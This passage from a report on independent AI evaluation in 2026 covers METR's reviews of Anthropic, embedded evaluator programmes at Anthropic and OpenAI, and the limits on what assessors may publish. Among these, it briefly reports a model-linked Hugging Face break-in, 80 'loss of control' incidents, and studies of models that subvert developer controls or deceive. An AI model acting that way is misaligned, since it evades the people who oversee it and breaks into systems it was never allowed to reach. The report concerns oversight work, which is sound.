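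METR also had extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR used much of the same evidence in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers can therefore see that METR and Anthropic disagree about the threshold, but are less able to judge who is right.

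### Embedded evaluators, promised and in place

Outside evaluators used to test mostly the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because it happened much earlier in development. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says these evaluators would get employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment.

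Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team employee-level access to its models. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without approval, and Anthropic can redact only limited kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of model architecture. Under the terms of METR's November assessment, the company could redact any non-public information.

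Other evaluators at Anthropic have fewer rights than METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes a three-level system, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators at the lowest level, including the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, conduct narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named four assessors.

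| Assessor | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developer's controls, including during internal use | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or other evidence establishes it |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and the monitoring of models | The first study of misbehaviour covers only that run |
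| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture deception and similar behaviour | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the work most relevant to limited internal use, describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. OpenAI has agreed to provide monitoring systems and flagged behaviour.

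During a six-week pilot with OpenAI that starts in early December, Transluce's staff will be able to read models' raw reasoning and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. However, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says this is "not comparable" to employee-level access. The public won't see findings about internal-only models, but an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

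Tomek Korbak, a co-author of the deployment simulation paper whom OpenAI has since fired, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wants to abandon quietly. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group, who objects that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and their planned work but agrees that the programme falls short of the promise.

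None of OpenAI's four assessors has announced plans to check a replay forecast against live rates, although this would take fairly modest access. An assessor could draw a random sample of 200,000 live conversations, run the frozen grader on OpenAI's computers, and read the flagged answers and some of the others. If the live rate were 30 per 100,000, the grader would flag about 60 answers, enough to measure the rate to within about 25%. One person could read those 60 in a day or two. The conversations could stay inside the company, and the assessor would need to publish only the counts.

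### What the rules require

In September, six of the companies signed a White House accord that includes a voluntary pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. However, NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) notes that evaluators have no uniform set of rules. Unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic says this does not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denies seeking approval over the full text of reports. Some experts told Reuters that without agreed standards and legislation, the companies could dictate how others examine their models.

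Transluce plans to document the terms of its pilot using AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum that covers the conditions under which evaluators work. It will also report which access requests OpenAI approved or declined. These disclosures will help readers judge how independent the assessment was, but they don't oblige OpenAI to hand over any logs.

A court might see the logs. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the case proceeds, the state may be able to demand internal records of those incidents. To calculate failure rates, it would also need to know how many sessions had no incident.
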